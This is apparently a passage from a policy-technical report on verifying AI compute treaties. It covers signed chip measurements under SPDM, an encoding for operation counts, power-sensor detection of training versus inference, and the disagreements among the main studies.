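The parties would also have to agree on what counts as an operation. A multiplication followed by an addition could count as one operation or two, and an 8-bit multiplication takes less work than a 16-bit one.

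### Where SPDM has room for new claims

DMTF left several places in SPDM where others can add their own content.

| Extension point | Who defines the content | Maximum size | Covered by the chip's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-defined messages | A standards body or a registered organisation | About 65,000 bytes, more in a large format | Only if their author adds rules for this |
| Free-form manifest | The chip maker | About 65,000 bytes | Yes |
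| Structured manifest | A standards body or a registered organisation | About 65,000 bytes | Yes |
| Opaque data in a measurement response | The chip maker, or the standard for the connection | 1,024 bytes recommended | Yes |
| Context field | The requester | 8 bytes | Yes; the chip copies it into its answer |
| Events | A standards body or a registered organisation | About 65,000 bytes of detail per event | No; session keys protect them |

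Vendor-defined messages and structured manifests start with an identifier, so a verifier knows whose format to use. The first part of the identifier is a code for a registry or standards body, such as 0x3 for PCI-SIG or 0x4 for the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). The second part is the organisation's number in that registry. If the standards body itself defines the format, there is no second part. An inspectorate with its own IANA number could publish formats for treaty claims without asking DMTF to revise SPDM.

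A structured manifest is a better place for a report than a vendor-defined message because it is part of an ordinary signed measurement response. The chip's usual signatures don't cover vendor-defined messages, so the format's designer has to specify how to add them to the signed record. These messages are better suited to commands, such as an instruction to lower a bandwidth limit, inside a session in which the chip has authenticated the inspectorate.

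The chip can use events to notify the inspectorate of a change without waiting for the next check. The inspectorate first opens a session and subscribes to the event types it wants. It could define one type for a change of mode and another for an operation count that passes a limit. The chip numbers the events from zero in each session, so the inspectorate can detect a lost event from a gap in the numbers. But the chip doesn't sign the events, so the inspectorate could not use them to convince a third party.

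The device-specific part of TDISP's interface report can hold extra facts. A maker could put a link setting there, and the lock could keep the setting fixed while the interface was running. But the device doesn't sign that report, so a signed SPDM measurement is the better place for a treaty claim, even on a chip that supports TDISP.

### A sample encoding of an operation count

If an agreement requires each chip to report how many operations it performed between two inspections, the simplest method is a counter that never resets. The inspector takes a signed reading at each visit and subtracts the first from the second. The inspector's own clock measures the period, so the chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock.

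The reading could be a structured manifest in one measurement block:

| Field | Bytes | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement index | 1 | 0xFD, reserved for manifests |
| Measurement specification | 1 | 0x01, DMTF's format |
| Size of the rest | 2 | 25 |
| Type of value | 1 | 0x8A, a structured manifest as raw data |
| Size of the value | 2 | 22 |
| Registry | 1 | 0x4, IANA |
| Length of the organisation's number | 1 | 4 |
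| Organisation's number | 4 | The inspectorate's IANA number |
| Claim type and format version | 2 | Operation count, version 1 |
| Counting rule | 2 | Rule 1 |
| Total operations, in units of 10¹² | 8 | 6,236,800,000 |
| Number of restarts | 4 | 17 |
| **Total** | **29** | |

DMTF has defined the first eight fields. The inspectorate would define the last four, including their byte order, which SPDM does not specify for raw data.

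If the reading at the previous visit was 5,200,000,000, the chip has since performed:

(6,236,800,000 − 5,200,000,000) × 10¹² ≈ 1.04 × 10²¹ operations

This matches 30 days at the average speed assumed earlier. The unit of 10¹² operations is necessary because an eight-byte field counting single operations would overflow after about 13 hours at that speed.

With a P-384 signature, a response containing only this block would take 175 bytes, and the responses from the whole rack would total 12,600 bytes. The verifier should check that the signed request asked for raw data, because the chip might otherwise return only a hash of the manifest.

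Some chips would need a variation on this format. A chip that already has a different manifest at index 0xFD would have to combine the two. A chip that uses an older version of SPDM may not support structured manifests, but could use a free-form one instead. A chip that refreshes its measurements only at start-up would be unsuitable.

The format is the easy part. The table shows what else the claim needs.

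| Requirement | What would meet it |
|---|---|
| Identifier, order of the fields and counting rule | A registered data format |
| Adding up the counts from different makers' chips | Software in the inspectorate's verifier |
| Putting the current count in the signed response | New firmware |
| Keeping the total through restarts | New firmware and storage that the operator can't erase |
| Counting in every mode, including confidential mode | New firmware if the existing counters can run in that mode, otherwise new silicon |
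| Preventing the operator from stopping or resetting the count | Probably new silicon |

A maker could perhaps build a trial version with new firmware alone, using counters like those in the H100. The trial version would let two governments test the format and compare counts from different products. It would also expose careless errors in a company's declarations. But its counts would not be strong evidence if a state were willing to attack its own chips.

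### Telling training from inference

An operation count doesn't distinguish training from inference, and no accelerator is known to sign a report of which one it is running. Software can often infer which from other data. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from a cluster's power use, network traffic and processor activity. However, the operators in those tests were not trying to deceive anyone, and operators under a treaty might also control the software that collects the data.

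Inspectors could instead attach their own sensor. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to a power supply line of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The GPU ran a small language model with 168 million parameters, alternately training it and doing declared work, which meant answering requests or sitting idle. In several runs Kimpson disguised the training, for example by alternating it with inference, running both at once or making its timing irregular.

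The detector learned only from recordings of declared work and flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including the disguised kinds. On a separate test day, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

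Kimpson describes two other 2026 studies that trained their detectors on labelled examples of both kinds of work. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy and Rahman and Tajdari 98%, but some disguises the detectors had not seen reduced detection to as low as 43%. In Gargiulo and Kulp's study, an extra test for each update of the model brought detection back to at least 98%.

The main weakness of Kimpson's method is that inspectors have to record the declared work on the operator's own chip. If they forget one kind of declared work, the detector will usually raise constant false alarms, which at least reveals the mistake. An operator who secretly runs training during the recording can do more harm. Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the 340 windows of declared work (about 28 minutes) used to set the alarm level. The detector then missed one of the disguised runs completely.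 It still flagged over 99% of ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it with an open training run would have thought it was working.

The experiment covered one GPU and one small model. It also assumed that the operator could not touch the probe and did not adapt the disguises to evade the detector. It does not show how well the method would work on thousands of GPUs training a model many times larger.

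SPDM could still be useful here, because the responder doesn't have to be an accelerator. An inspectorate could build a sensor with its own device key and have it return its readings as signed measurements. The evidence would not depend on the GPU's maker, but inspectors would have to seal the sensor in place.

### Showing which model ran

A party may also have to prove that it ran a particular model, or trained one as declared. This requires evidence about the program, the data and the model's weights (the numbers set during training). A GPU's signed measurements cover its firmware and configuration but none of these.

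One way to check a claim about training is to repeat part of it. The developer regularly saves the weights and records which data it used. Inspectors then choose segments at random, rerun them from the saved weights and check that the recorded data leads to the next saved copy. In a version by Shavit that Ansari describes, the chip's firmware saves and hashes the weights, so the developer can't easily invent the record afterwards. An SPDM measurement extension log could hold those hashes in its existing format, but the chip maker would have to write the firmware that produces them.

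Repeating the work requires a computer cluster that both governments trust not to leak the model. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the unsolved tasks, along with developing tests for code and data designed to deceive the check. For inference, the same model can also give slightly different results for the same input, so the inspector needs to know how much variation to expect when no one is cheating.

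Inspectors don't have to account for every hour of every chip. Scher and Thiergart describe an accounting method in which a data centre shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 95% of that time, 360,000 chip-hours remain. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, this is enough for:

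360,000 × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5.2 × 10²³ operations

The operator would need more than 19 months of such gaps to reach 10²⁵. An inspectorate should therefore add up the gaps over the whole agreement and across all of a party's data centres, instead of judging each month separately.

Confidential virtual machines are another approach that doesn't need new chips. The parties could agree on a program that hashes the model's weights before loading them and records each job. The processor would sign a hash of the program, and TDISP would tie the GPU to the virtual machine. The claim about the model would come from the program and the processor's report, not from the GPU. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar method for confirming that the model a country submits for safety tests is the one it uses.

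Ansari thinks this kind of workload attestation still requires research, mainly because confidential computing did not work across multiple GPUs. That objection is partly out of date, since Nvidia's B200 now supports it across eight GPUs, but the largest training runs use thousands. An operator who extracted the processor's attestation key could also forge the report for a program that never ran.

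### Where the main studies disagree

The main studies agree that most technical methods for verifying use are not ready, but they differ on which are closest. Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority of the methods they reviewed to need years of research. The exception is one form of FlexHEG, which they think engineers could design and test in less than two years and then fit to existing chips. Besides counting operations, a FlexHEG processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared workload, or control which other chips the chip communicates with.

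Seventeen months later, Ansari still classed FlexHEG as a plausible idea with no working prototype. The two judgements are compatible if nobody had funded the work in the meantime. He quotes the designers as "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they warn that early versions may have to compromise on security.

Ansari cites an estimate that operation counts built into the chip would take five and a half to eight years to develop and deploy widely. If a chipmaker started in January 2027, such chips would become common between mid-2032 and early 2035. He worries that by then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to require the new hardware everywhere.

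Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about functions inside the chip in the long run, because these could leave the smallest margin of error. The chips would record traces of their activity for confidential analysis. For existing chips, they prefer external devices, which inspectors can fit afterwards and don't depend on the chip maker. They give no date for either approach.

The studies also differ on how well power measurements can classify workloads. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought this would probably be difficult against a hostile state, though easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The 2026 experiments make the method look more promising, but did not test it against an operator with a state's resources.

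Koopmanschap and Barten are most confident about chips already under inspection. They argue that inspectors, cameras, external sensors, on-chip checks and repeated workloads would together be sufficient. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. This would work even if every method of identifying workloads failed, because a chip without power can't train anything. But Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, and a government might refuse to shut down a data centre worth billions of dollars over an ambiguous reading.

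Their comparison of eight proposals shows little agreement on methods. Five include limits on bandwidth or delay between chips, four include on-chip checks, and four include cryptographic proof of training. Three would rerun declared workloads, and only two would limit a chip's speed or numerical precision.

### Claims by format, measurement and trust

In the table, "format" means a place in the existing standards to record the claim, and "measurement" means a way for current equipment to establish that the claim is true. The last column lists what an inspector would still have to trust or check by other means.

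| Claim | Format | Measurement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the declared chip | SPDM certificates and challenge | Yes, through the device key | The maker's certificates, and that nobody has extracted the key |
| It has permitted firmware | SPDM measurements | Yes, usually at start-up | The chip's start-up code and the reference values |
| These are all the chips | None | No | Production records and searches |
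| The chip is in the declared place | Timed SPDM challenge | Only a maximum distance | The landmark servers and the chip's signing time |
| It is in a permitted mode | SPDM measurements | Yes, for some settings at the time of the check | The start-up code, and a permanent log for the time between checks |
| Its links stay within a limit | Structured manifest | No built-in limit in current chips | Inspectors who check the cables and seal the enclosure |
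| It performed a certain number of operations | Structured manifest | Counters in the H100, but not protected ones | A counter that the operator can't stop or reset |
| It ran inference, not training | Signed readings from a sensor | Only in small experiments with external sensors | The sensor, its seal and an honest reference recording |
| It ran the declared model | Hash in a log or in the processor's report | Not by the GPU; possibly by a program in a confidential virtual machine | The processor and the program, or a trusted cluster for repeating the work |
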